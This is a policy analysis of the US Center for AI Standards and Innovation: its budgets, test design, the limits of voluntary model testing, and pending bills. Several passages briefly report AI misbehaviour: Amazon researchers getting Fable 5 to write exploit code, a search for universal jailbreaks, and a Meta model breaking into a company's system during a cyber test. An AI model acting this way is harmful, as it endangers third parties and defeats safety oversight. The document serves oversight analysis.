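Whether two photos show the same person has a definite answer, but a response to a question about growing a pathogen can be partly useful, or useful only to someone with training. AITE avoids this problem by choosing tasks with a known answer. TREC used human assessors, and its experience shows that assessors who disagree can still rank systems reliably, which may be all a buyer needs. But an official who must decide whether any model gives dangerous help needs to know how much help the models give, and assessors differ on that.

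NIST can reuse its face photos for years because developers never receive them, but the Center may have to retire a question once it reaches a developer's servers. TREC prepared new requests for each round. This would also work for frontier models, but experts would have to keep writing difficult questions that they might use only once.

A four-month gap between entries suits software that customers install and keep, but a company can change a cloud model at any time without renaming it. The Center could attach each result to a dated version and mark that result as outdated once the developer reports a significant change. Old results would stay public without appearing to describe the current product.

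NIST may also test a different system from the one people buy. Its agreement lets companies submit software they do not sell, and Carrier Management (2019) noted that the algorithms in the demographic study ran without the companies' cloud systems. With frontier models, the difference is often deliberate, as when the Center tests a version without safeguards. After release, the Center should repeat a sample of its tests on the public product, using an ordinary account that the company can't single out for special treatment.

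NIST's publication rule is the hardest to apply to frontier AI models. NIST supplemented its demographic study with more than 1,200 pages of charts, none of which could help anyone build a weapon. A similar record for a frontier model could include the questions that got it to give dangerous help. The Center could still publish some results for named models. Britain's AI Security Institute reports how many steps of a simulated cyberattack each model completes, but it doesn't release the attack itself. When a test concerns nuclear weapons, the Center would probably have to keep even the scores secret.

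## Paying for the institute and the testbeds

A frontier testbed needs money every year for computing time, new tasks and the people who write them. The Center's funding for all its work stayed at about $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop.

### Five years of budgets

The Center has no account of its own. Its money is part of a larger line for AI in NIST's research account. NIST's total funding is a poor guide to the Center's because it changes mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

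| Fiscal year | The Center | NIST as a whole | Law that provides the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Did not exist | $1.63 billion | Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023 |
| 2024 | $10 million | $1.46 billion | Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024 |
| 2025 | $10 million | $1.16 billion | Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025 |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | $1.85 billion | Public Law 119-74 |
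| 2027 | $27 million requested | $854 million requested | No full-year law by 12 November 2026 |

NIST's total funding jumped in 2026 almost entirely because of earmarks, which fund projects chosen by individual members of Congress. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists $663 million in earmarks. Excluding earmarks, NIST received about 2% more than in 2025, and funding for its laboratory programs fell from $857 million to $844 million. Its AI funding still grew, from $51 million to $56 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

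Other agencies also transfer money to NIST's research account. In fiscal 2025 it received $1.5 million from the Justice Department for work on law enforcement standards and $4.3 million from the General Services Administration to modernize information technology. The submission does not describe either sum as funding for AI testing.

The two chambers have proposed very different totals for NIST, and both have rejected the deep cuts that the White House wanted.

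| Fiscal year | President's request | House bill | Senate bill | Final amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $832 million | $1.28 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.85 billion |
| 2027 | $854 million | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion | Undecided |

For 2026, MeriTalk reported the House subcommittee's figure and a request for $325 million less than in 2025. *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill* (Friedman, 2025) gave the Senate committee's figure. The final bill reached the President on 22 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026).

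### What "up to $10 million" means

The Center's amount for 2026 comes from the explanatory statement that accompanies the law, which Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* quotes. NIST must spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for expanding this work through the Center. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have given the Center $4 million, spent $51 million on other AI research, and still followed the statement.

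An explanatory statement is not normally law. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that when Congress appropriates a lump sum, an agency may choose how to divide it, whatever the accompanying reports recommend. A Secretary could therefore legally shrink the Center, though agencies usually follow the reports because the same committees will write next year's budget.

NIST's submission lists $56 million for AI in 2026 and a "base" of $11 million for the Center, each $1 million more than in the statement. The Center's extra $1 million may include an adjustment for inflation or money from elsewhere in the AI line.

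The 2026 law gives the Center some protection of another kind. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*, agencies need congressional approval before they shift money to eliminate a program, relocate offices or employees, or cut more than 5% of a program's staff or funding. This requirement could stop a Secretary from closing the Center mid-year, if the Center counts as a program rather than a small part of NIST's AI program. It would be less likely to stop the White House from borrowing three senior officials, and Congress has to renew it every year.

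Congress could fix the Center's budget more firmly by setting a minimum in the appropriations act itself. Drafters already do this for their priorities. The Senate's draft for 2027, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released in November, requires the Commerce Department's trade agency to spend "not less than $16,400,000" on enforcing duties against unfairly priced Chinese imports. A similar one-sentence clause would require NIST to spend a minimum amount on the Center.

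### The request for 2027

Both recent administrations have asked Congress for more money for the Center. President Biden requested almost $50 million for it in fiscal 2025, and Congress provided $10 million. The Trump administration's request for 2027 would raise its budget to $27 million while cutting NIST's total budget by more than half. AI is the only NIST research program that would grow. Fundamental and applied measurement research would lose $53 million and cybersecurity about $5 million.

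These cuts matter to the Center because it relies on NIST's other laboratories. H.R. 9363 would leave writing standards to them, and the Information Technology Laboratory helped the Center write its guidance on the statistics of evaluations. The request would keep the rest of NIST's AI line at about $46 million. That money presumably covers the AI Technology Evaluation, which would have to grow from three tests to hundreds on a nearly flat budget.

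Of the $16 million increase, NIST would spend $11 million on rapid testing of American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. Gates and Szakal's slides give the increase as $17 million, for a total of $28 million. Gates and Szakal seem to have counted an inflation adjustment for the whole AI budget line as part of the Center's increase.

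With the increase, NIST's target is to publish eight reports on tests of frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year by 2029, compared with four in 2027 and five in 2029 without it. In the spring, the administration asked for money to publish evaluations, but by June, according to press reports, it had told the Center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Appropriators who dislike the halt could make the $5 million conditional on meeting the target.

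The target is still a crude measure of performance. The increase works out to $4 million for each of the four additional reports, but most of the Center's tests never lead to a public report. An office could also meet the target by publishing eight thin reports on easy subjects.

In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its subcommittee for NIST, asking Congress to increase funding for NIST and the Center. They did not suggest an amount. The signatories included AI safety groups, universities, the software company Workday and a software industry association.

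### The House and Senate bills for 2027

The House Appropriations Committee sent its bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), to the full House on 15 May. The bill would give NIST $1.3 billion, compared with the President's request of $854 million. The difference comes from $275 million in earmarks and $175 million for centers that advise small manufacturers, both outside NIST's own laboratory programs. The laboratories would get $725 million, slightly less than the President requested and, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, $119 million less than in 2026. To give the Center its full $27 million, the House would have to cut NIST's other research slightly more than the President proposed.

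Gates and Szakal's slides list the House amounts for NIST's main accounts but include no House figure for the Center. Appropriators would normally put such a figure in the report that accompanied the House bill.

On 12 November, six weeks into fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill, an explanatory statement and a summary. The text was still marked as a draft for markup. The summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI among the fields the money should support, but it lists no separate amount for the Center. The introduction to the *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* is just as general about AI.

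When Congress misses the 1 October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running at about the previous year's rate. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Text* announced one for 2027. If Congress enacted it on the usual terms, the Center is still operating on about $10 million a year and cannot count on money for the 34 new posts. This kind of funding can last a full year. Congress never passed a regular fiscal 2025 bill for the Commerce Department and relied on a full-year continuing act, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

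### Authorizations larger than the budget

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the Center, twice its current budget but $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. Congress can appropriate more than an earlier law authorized. House rules let members object when it does, but the House often waives those rules. The more likely problem is political, since an appropriator who wanted to hold the Center to $20 million could point out that its own supporters chose the figure.

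Obernolte does not think $20 million is enough. At the June markup he offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, the figure in his discussion draft with Trahan. He withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the Center would need. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. At a hearing in July, Obernolte repeated that the Center probably needed closer to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that it could use more resources but did not endorse a number.

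A larger authorization would show that the committee wants the Center to grow, but it would not guarantee the money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $10 billion for NIST over fiscal 2023 to 2027. Congress appropriated about $6.1 billion in the first four of those years, even counting earmarks. Reaching the authorized total would take almost $4 billion in 2027, which neither chamber has proposed. Authorization would also not guarantee the much larger sums that sponsors have sought for the Energy Department, such as the $2.4 billion a year in the original Department of Energy AI Act.

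The administration's $27 million request is the most useful figure for supporters in the short run, because appropriators could provide that amount without waiting for H.R. 9363.

### Whether NIST could spend more

Supporters also have to show that NIST can use a larger budget. In fiscal 2025, NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million to salaries, contracts and other expenses. Its 81 AI posts were filled by the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. NIST planned to catch up in 2026 by committing $70 million, $14 million more than Congress provided that year, presumably using money left over from earlier years.

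These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so the Center may have spent its own share. The change of administration also disrupted hiring across the government in 2025. Still, the figures suggest that hiring staff can be as hard as getting funding. Kratsios told the committee that experts in testing can easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty", a few years in government before they return to industry or research.

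The budget request shows the size of the pay problem. Most of the 34 new posts, including those for senior specialists in offensive cyber operations, would pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. NIST allowed for slow hiring by budgeting for only 25 full-time staff in the first year. H.R. 9363 would let the Center pay up to 15 experts more than the normal scales allow, but 15 such salaries would use up a large part of a $20 million budget.

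### What Britain spends

In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year, or roughly $85 million to $90 million. That is more than eight times what the Center received in 2026 and more than three times what the administration has requested for 2027. Obernolte's $100 million would bring the Center's funding to about the same level as the British institute's.

The two budgets cover somewhat different things. The British institute gives grants to outside researchers and runs a larger research program of its own. The Center can call on experts from other American agencies without paying their salaries. The British institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, and its £66 million budget may not fully reflect the value of that access.

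The comparison is still useful because the two institutes test many of the same models, which takes similar equipment and expertise. The Center could use some of what its British counterpart builds, as it did in their joint tests. But it would then depend on another government's priorities, and the British institute cannot test a model against classified American information about nuclear weapons.

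### What $10 million can buy

A simple budget shows how little the Center can do on its current funding. Suppose it has 30 staff, each costing $250,000 a year. The average salary for the 34 posts in the request is about $146,000, or about $200,000 with benefits at the request's rate of 37%. The other $50,000 would cover equipment, office costs, travel and higher pay for a few experts.

Thirty people would then cost $7.5 million, leaving $2.5 million for everything else. In 2026, the computing for one model's attempts on a single mathematics benchmark reportedly cost more than $220,000. At that price, $2.5 million would pay for 11 such runs. The Center has agreements with five developers, and testing one model from each for cyber, biological and autonomous research abilities on that scale would take 15 runs, more than it could afford.

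The next table applies the same prices to other budgets. The staff numbers are assumptions, except in the third row, which adds the 34 posts in the request to the original 30.

| Annual budget | Staff | Left after staff costs | Runs at $220,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, the 2026 level | 30 | $2.5 million | 11 |
| $20 million, as in H.R. 9363 | 50 | $7.5 million | 34 |
| $27 million, the 2027 request | 64 | $11 million | 50 |
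| $100 million, as in the House draft | 200 | $50 million | 227 |

The result depends heavily on the price of a run. At an assumed average of $10 per million tokens, the five billion tokens needed for 50 long attempts at a cyber range would cost $50,000. At that price, the Center's current budget would cover 50 such sets of attempts. Many shorter tests cost far less, but a run can cost more if testers give the model more time and attempts.

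The Center's budget would also have to cover expenses other than computing. Paying ten experts $150 an hour to be timed on a 20-hour task would cost $30,000 for one human baseline. A biology trial with volunteers in a laboratory could cost as much as several large runs. With $10 million a year, the Center would have to choose between testing more models and checking its tests carefully.

Pay and benefits account for only $5.1 million of the $16 million increase NIST requested. The categories most likely to include computing are equipment, outside services, and communications and utilities, which together come to $5.9 million. Research contracts would take another $3 million. For a sponsor who wants the Center to run more tests, how the budget divides the money matters as well as the total.

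### Letting developers pay for computing

When the Center tests a model on a developer's servers, the developer can provide the computing for free. This probably makes the Center's real budget larger than it looks. It also means taxpayers don't have to pay a company to have its own product tested, and the company contributes more as its models become more expensive to run.

The company could then control how much testing takes place. If it allowed ten attempts when the testers wanted 100, they might be unable to rule out a dangerous ability. It could also provide more computing for tests that its model is likely to pass. An agreement made before the model arrives could prevent this by setting a minimum amount of computing for each type of test. The Center's report should state who paid for the computing and whether the testers ran out of it.

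Federal law complicates larger gifts. Agencies generally cannot add outside money to their appropriations unless a statute allows it, so that Congress controls how much they spend. The Commerce Department has some authority to accept gifts, but a clause specifically covering computing credits for tests would reassure lawyers for both the department and the donors.

### Charging fees

NIST already charges customers for instrument calibrations and reference materials. The Great American AI Act draft would let the Center charge fees as part of its system for licensing auditors. The Center could keep the money only if Congress allowed it, since agencies normally have to deposit what they collect in the Treasury. The Senate's draft for 2027 makes such an exception for the Commerce Department's trade agency, letting it keep $12 million in fees.

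Fees work best when companies can't avoid the service. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies to review their applications, and they pay because they cannot sell a new drug without approval. But a developer can release an AI model without the Center's test. If the Center charged $500,000 for a test, a large company might pay but a startup or university laboratory probably would not, and the Center would then know least about the developers with the weakest safety teams.

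Fees could also affect the Center's judgment. If a few companies provided most of its budget, its managers would worry that a harsh report might drive one of them away. A levy on every developer above a certain size would reduce both problems, because a company would pay the same whether or not it took part and whatever the Center found. But a compulsory levy would be hard to fit into a bill that its sponsors promise is entirely voluntary.

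### Borrowing people and laboratory budgets

Agencies can lend each other staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, universities, some nonprofits and the contractors that run the national laboratories can also lend employees to the government for up to four years. These loans would suit the tours of duty that Kratsios proposed, and a university can keep paying a professor whose salary the Center could not match. AI companies cannot lend their employees under this law, which is probably good because the Center tests their products.

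Borrowed staff answer partly to their home institution, which can call them back, possibly in the middle of a 30-day test. When they leave, they take their knowledge of the Center's tasks with them. A testbed could manage with borrowed specialists for particular threats but should have permanent staff to maintain its tests and records.

The Energy Department's budgets are the largest possible source of help. Its Office of Science alone received $8.4 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Eos. MeriTalk put the office's increase that year at $160 million, which is 16 times the Center's budget.

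A testbed that drew on both NIST and the Energy Department would depend on two appropriations bills, because different subcommittees fund them. Congress passed both bills in one package for 2026. In another year it might pass one bill and fund the other agency through a continuing resolution. The Energy Department's laboratories could then have money for a new testbed while NIST had none to design the tests, or the reverse. Sponsors could reduce this risk by asking both subcommittees to include matching amounts and by letting each agency carry unspent testbed money into the next year.

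## Judging what a voluntary test proves

A larger budget would let the Center test more models, but developers would still decide which models it gets. Those decisions affect what anyone can conclude from the results, even if the Center designs every test well and reports the results honestly.

### What the developer still decides

A company's most basic decision is whether to take part. One that suspects a problem has more reason to stay away than one that expects a good result, so the tested models may be safer on average than the untested ones. This distortion is called a selection effect. It can also work in the opposite direction, since a company may want the government's experts to look at the model that worries it.

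A developer that takes part also chooses which model to submit. It might submit its flagship and leave out a cheaper version with weaker safeguards or a model that only its own staff use. The Center signs agreements with companies rather than for particular models, so a customer who hears that a company "works with the government on testing" may wrongly assume that someone tested the product on sale.

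The developer also decides when to hand the model over. An early version may differ from the product. But if the testers get the final version two days before launch, they can run only their quickest tests, and they may report few findings simply because they had little time.

Finally, a company with a say over publication will agree more readily to release a good result than a bad one, so the published results will look better than the full set. H.R. 9363 would give companies this say only over the details they supply. In 2026 the White House took the decision away from both the companies and the Center by halting the published assessments. That prevents companies from releasing only the flattering ones, but it also leaves the public with no new assessments.

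### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much the first of these decisions can matter. Of 1,000 models, 200 carry a serious hazard, such as the ability to give real help in making a pathogen. Developers suspect which models are hazardous but don't know for certain, so they submit half of the hazardous models and 90% of the safe ones. The Center's test catches 80% of the hazardous models submitted and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

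| Group | Hazardous | Safe | Total | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Not tested | 100 | 80 | 180 | 56% |
| Tested | 100 | 720 | 820 | 12% |
| Tested and flagged | 80 | 72 | 152 | 53% |
| Tested and passed | 20 | 648 | 668 | 3% |

In this example, a pass lowers the chance that a model is hazardous from 20% to 3%. But the Center finds only 80 of the 200 hazardous models, or 40%. If developers submitted every model, the same test would find 160, or 80%.

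An official could truthfully announce that the Center had tested 82% of all models and that 97% of those that passed were safe. Yet the Center would have missed 120 hazardous models, 100 of them because nobody submitted them.

A better test would not help much. If it caught 90% of hazards, the Center would find 45% of the hazardous models, and even a perfect test would find only half. If developers instead submitted three-quarters of their hazardous models, the Center would find 60% with its existing test.

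The hazard rate among models that pass is also a poor way to judge the scheme. If everyone took part, 40 hazardous models would pass along with 720 safe ones, so the rate would rise from 3% to about 5%. A pass would be slightly weaker evidence of safety, but the Center would find twice as many hazards.

If developers mostly submitted the models that worried them, say 90% of the hazardous ones and half of the safe ones, about 31% of tested models would be hazardous, compared with 5% of untested ones. The Center would find 72% of all hazardous models, but 9% of the models that passed would still be hazardous. Someone reading a single published pass could not tell which of these situations applied without knowing who had stayed out and why.

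### The economic case for leaving it voluntary

Economists have a good argument that such a scheme might not need to be mandatory. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that companies may voluntarily disclose nearly everything if buyers treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five companies have safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each knows its own score and can prove it for free. If none of them publishes, buyers assume each has the average score of 60, so the companies with 100 and 80 gain by publishing. Buyers then assume an average of 40 for the other three, so the company with 60 publishes. The average falls to 30, so the company with 40 publishes too. Only the company with 20 stays silent, and buyers can work out its score.

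The same logic would apply to the Center if everyone could see which developers had declined a cheap test. In the worked example, informed customers would assume a 56% chance of a hazard in any untested model. A developer with a safe model would therefore want it tested, and each safe model that left the untested group would raise the assumed chance of a hazard for the rest. Nearly every developer would end up taking part without a law requiring it.

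The argument depends on several conditions, and the one most likely to fail is that outsiders can see who took the test. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that a company can withhold bad news when investors can't tell whether it has any news. Suppose each of the five companies has an even chance of having taken the test, and buyers can't see which ones did. Most silent companies are then untested, so buyers value a silent company at about 51. A tested company with a score of 60 or more still publishes, but one with 40 or 20 does better by staying silent.

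The burden of testing has a similar effect even when participation is visible. If taking the test and publishing the result is as bad for a company as losing 15 points of score, the company with 40 will stay silent, because it would end up with the equivalent of 25 when buyers already assume 30. For a frontier developer, the burden is more delay, staff time and exposed secrets than money. An honest developer with a safe model might also hesitate because the Center could wrongly flag it, as it did 72 safe models in the worked example.

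The argument fails more directly when results are secret, because a company can't distinguish itself with a good result that nobody may see. The company could announce the result itself, but buyers would have to take its word for it.

Buyers also have to draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing, and they often don't. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Nearly all the low-fat dressings already carried labels, while many fattier ones did not. Once every bottle had a label, the fattiest dressings lost market share, which suggests that shoppers had not fully understood what a missing label meant. Buyers of AI models may find a missing test result even harder to interpret, because a model's resistance to jailbreaks is far harder to understand than the fat in a salad dressing.

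### Which models the Center has tested

| Developer | Testing agreement with the Center | Models publicly linked to the Center's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since 2024, later renegotiated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | Since 2024, later renegotiated | o1, ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5.6 |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Since May 2026 | None named |
| Meta | None announced | None named |
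| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | None needed for downloadable models | Several, with published assessments |

The signatures fit the economists' prediction fairly well. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* claimed that every major American frontier laboratory was taking part, but it counted five companies and left out Meta. In June, CNA's *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* cited a New York Times report that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement. Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon. Neither Meta nor the government seems to have announced a signing since.

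OpenAI talked with administration officials about the importance of preserving the Center's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that a developer that expects to do well has a reason to want a credible tester. OpenAI may also have preferred a familiar civilian office to the security agencies.

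But each agreement covers a company, and the risk comes from particular models. NIST did not name the models counted in the total it announced in May, so outsiders can't work out which releases the Center missed. The clearest candidate is Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026 without an agreement in place. Google and xAI also released models before their agreements in May, although the Center could have tested some of them informally.

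A model that the government has not tested may still have been tested by others. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's system during a cybersecurity test by the private evaluator Irregular (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). Pardesi and Dey cited a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1. Similarly, Amazon's face recognition service was absent from NIST's tests in 2019, but others tested it.

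Officials told developers in August that the new voluntary testing framework would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Pardesi and Dey. This gap is strange because nobody can recall such a model after release. It also means that if the Center publishes nothing about an open-weight model, readers can't infer whether its developer was willing to take part.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

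In 2026 the administration made participation harder to see. The Commerce Department removed details of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website within a week of announcing them, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), though NIST's website carries the announcement. White House officials ordered the removal while they finished the June executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times article.

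The public has seen even less of the framework under that order. In August the White House declined to say how it would run the tests, what it would measure or whether it would publish any findings, according to Asianet Newsable's *META, GOOGL Stocks In Focus*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents anyway.

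This is close to the situation that Dye described. If a developer says nothing about government testing, it may have declined, failed, passed without permission to announce it, or never received an offer. Because silence can have innocent explanations, customers can't reasonably hold it against a company. Customers have also had little visible influence so far. The pressure on Meta to sign came from the administration, in confidential emails.

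Voluntary testing can produce public findings. Britain's AI Security Institute, like the Center, has no power to demand models. Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the Center. The Center may have found nothing the British had missed, or its findings may be classified or unpublished. Developers also choose what to include in these documents.

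### Whether a finding has changed a release

In 2025, OpenAI fixed the two flaws that the Center's staff had found in ChatGPT Agent. The government did far more to two releases in the summer of 2026, but it is not clear that the Center's findings were the reason in either case.

Before releasing Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations try to defeat the model's safeguards. On 12 June, days after the launch, the government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

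Amazon research prompted the directive. The company's staff had got Fable 5 to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reported Anthropic's argument that the same technique revealed nothing unique to its strongest models. The Center seems to have tested Fable days before it went offline, but Transformer concluded that those tests had little influence on the decision and attributed the outcome to a struggle among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the President.

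The government let some operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again on 27 June and lifted the controls on both models three days later, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that the Center's researchers tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". The article cited Anthropic for this, so the public learned of the government's verdict as praise passed on by the company whose safeguards were tested.

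Government testing played a more direct part in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of customers at the administration's request. OpenAI sent officials a list of customers and received feedback on it, but the criteria were unclear, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. The Center then ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported.

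Neither the government nor OpenAI has published a finding that explains the thirteen-day delay. The Center may have found a problem and seen it fixed, or it may equally have found nothing, and the tests only gave officials the confidence to stop objecting. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process, but that clearance is hard to interpret without a published standard.

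Five Democratic senators criticized what they called a "black-box" process in an August letter to the administration. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they warned that sudden restrictions could push customers toward Chinese models, and that American companies might become overcautious because they could not predict what officials would do. Unpredictability also affects who volunteers. Anthropic cooperated before launch and still had to withdraw its model, so other developers may reasonably conclude that taking part offers little protection. Refusing might not protect them either, since the government did not need a testing agreement to issue the directive.

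### What a pass supports, and for how long

A pass shows only that testers with a certain level of access and a certain amount of time did not find a particular hazard in a particular version of a model. A hospital that wants justified confidence in a product would also need to know how hard the testers looked, whether they drew out the model's full ability, and whether the product on sale is the one they tested.

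Fable 5 shows how easily people could read too much into a pass. Anthropic said that testers had spent a combined thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Amazon's researchers found a narrower method within days of the release. The two results are compatible, but a customer who knew only that Anthropic had tested the model with the government would have been surprised by Amazon's finding.

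How much a pass proves also depends on how common hazardous models are. The 3% in the worked example is based on a fifth of all models being hazardous. If half were, and developers and testers behaved in the same way, about 11% of the models that passed would be hazardous. Hazards could become more common as models become more capable, which would make a pass on the same test less reassuring.

No single validity period suits every pass, because the result stops applying when the developer significantly changes the model or its safeguards. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of introducing a hazard into a safe model. A model with a 3% chance of being hazardous when it passed would have about a 12% chance after five updates, the same chance as for a tested model whose result nobody had seen yet.

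Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous as people find new jailbreaks or build better tools around it. A sensible rule would have a pass expire after the next significant change or after a few months, whichever comes first. A finding that a model can do something dangerous stays valid longer, because the ability will normally remain until the developer addresses it.

### Remedies that need no compulsion

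Congress could limit several of the developer's choices by placing duties on the Center alone. The simplest duty would be to publish a list of participants by model, showing for each major release whether the Center tested the model beforehand, whether it offered to, and whether the developer declined. The list should include offers because the Center is small, and a developer should not look evasive if the Center had no staff free to test its model.

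Such a list would be useful even without test results. In the worked example, someone who doesn't know which models were tested must assume that every model has a 20% chance of a hazard. With the list, they could assume 12% for tested models and 56% for untested ones. The list would reveal that a model had been tested but no test questions or other secrets, so the security agencies would have little reason to object. It would also restore the condition most important to Grossman and Milgrom's argument. Some developers might refuse to sign an agreement that allowed the listing, but their refusal would be visible.

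To deal with timing, the agreement could set a fixed test window. The developer would have to deliver a near-final version a set number of days before release, and the Center would have to start promptly and finish by a set date. If the developer delivered late, the list would show how many days the testers had. The Center's deadline would matter just as much to companies. OpenAI objected to government-controlled access becoming the "long-term default" but said it wanted a repeatable process for future releases. A window with a known end would come closer to that than an open-ended delay.

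Results should also name the version tested. If the Center holds the model's weights, it could publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights file that changes if anyone alters the file. Otherwise the developer would have to supply a version number and confirm that it had released the same model. The Center should identify the safeguards separately, because Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier in front of the same model. A result from early June would still describe the model's abilities correctly, but its description of the protection against misuse would be wrong.

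None of this helps if a company can choose a lenient private tester and advertise that result instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed that a federal clearinghouse accredit private auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers. Developers who opted in would pay fees to fund the system. Because the clearinghouse would assign the work, auditors would not have to please developers to get more of it.

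Accreditation could also settle what government tests are for if private tests become routine. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, raised that question in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The Center could keep running the tests that need classified knowledge and check a sample of the auditors' other work. But the auditors would still need the developer's permission to see the model, and the developer with the most to hide could decline to join. The clearinghouse would therefore need to publish a list of its members, and customers would have to care which developers were missing.

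## Getting a bill through Congress

Congress could require the Center to publish a list of the models it has tested, which would not require companies to do anything. Bills that keep participation voluntary for companies find sponsors in both parties and do well in committee. Between July 2024 and June 2026, committees approved six bills to codify the Center, build testbeds or have the national laboratories assess AI risks. None of the six seems to have received a floor vote in either chamber.

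### How far each bill got

| Bill | Furthest point reached | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178 | Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote, July 2024 | Left out of the defense bill |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497 | House Science Committee approved it, September 2024 | No floor vote |
| Department of Energy AI Act, H.R. 9671 | House committee approved it by voice vote, 2024 | No floor vote |
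| Department of Energy AI Act, S. 4664 | Senate energy committee approved it, November 2024 | No floor vote |
| TEST AI Act, S. 3162 | Senate Commerce Committee sent it to the floor, December 2024 | No floor vote |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | House Science Committee approved it 29–0, June 2026 | No floor vote by early December |
| S. 1633, S. 3952 and H.R. 8516 | Referred to committee | No committee vote known |
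| Recent bills to compel tests or audits | Referred to committee | No committee vote known |

The compulsory bills have had less time to advance. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows Obernolte and Trahan's bill as pending since 23 July. The American AI Security Act, which would require government reviews before release, dates only from 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But age can't be the whole reason for their slow progress, since H.R. 9363 left committee a week after it was introduced.

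The Future of AI Innovation Act had an organized campaign behind it in 2024. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who led the bill with Todd Young, then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. Two days before the vote, more than 45 technology companies, industry groups and AI safety advocates wrote to the committee's leaders. They warned that without the Center the United States could lose its lead in AI standards and testing to "allies and adversaries alike", quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*.

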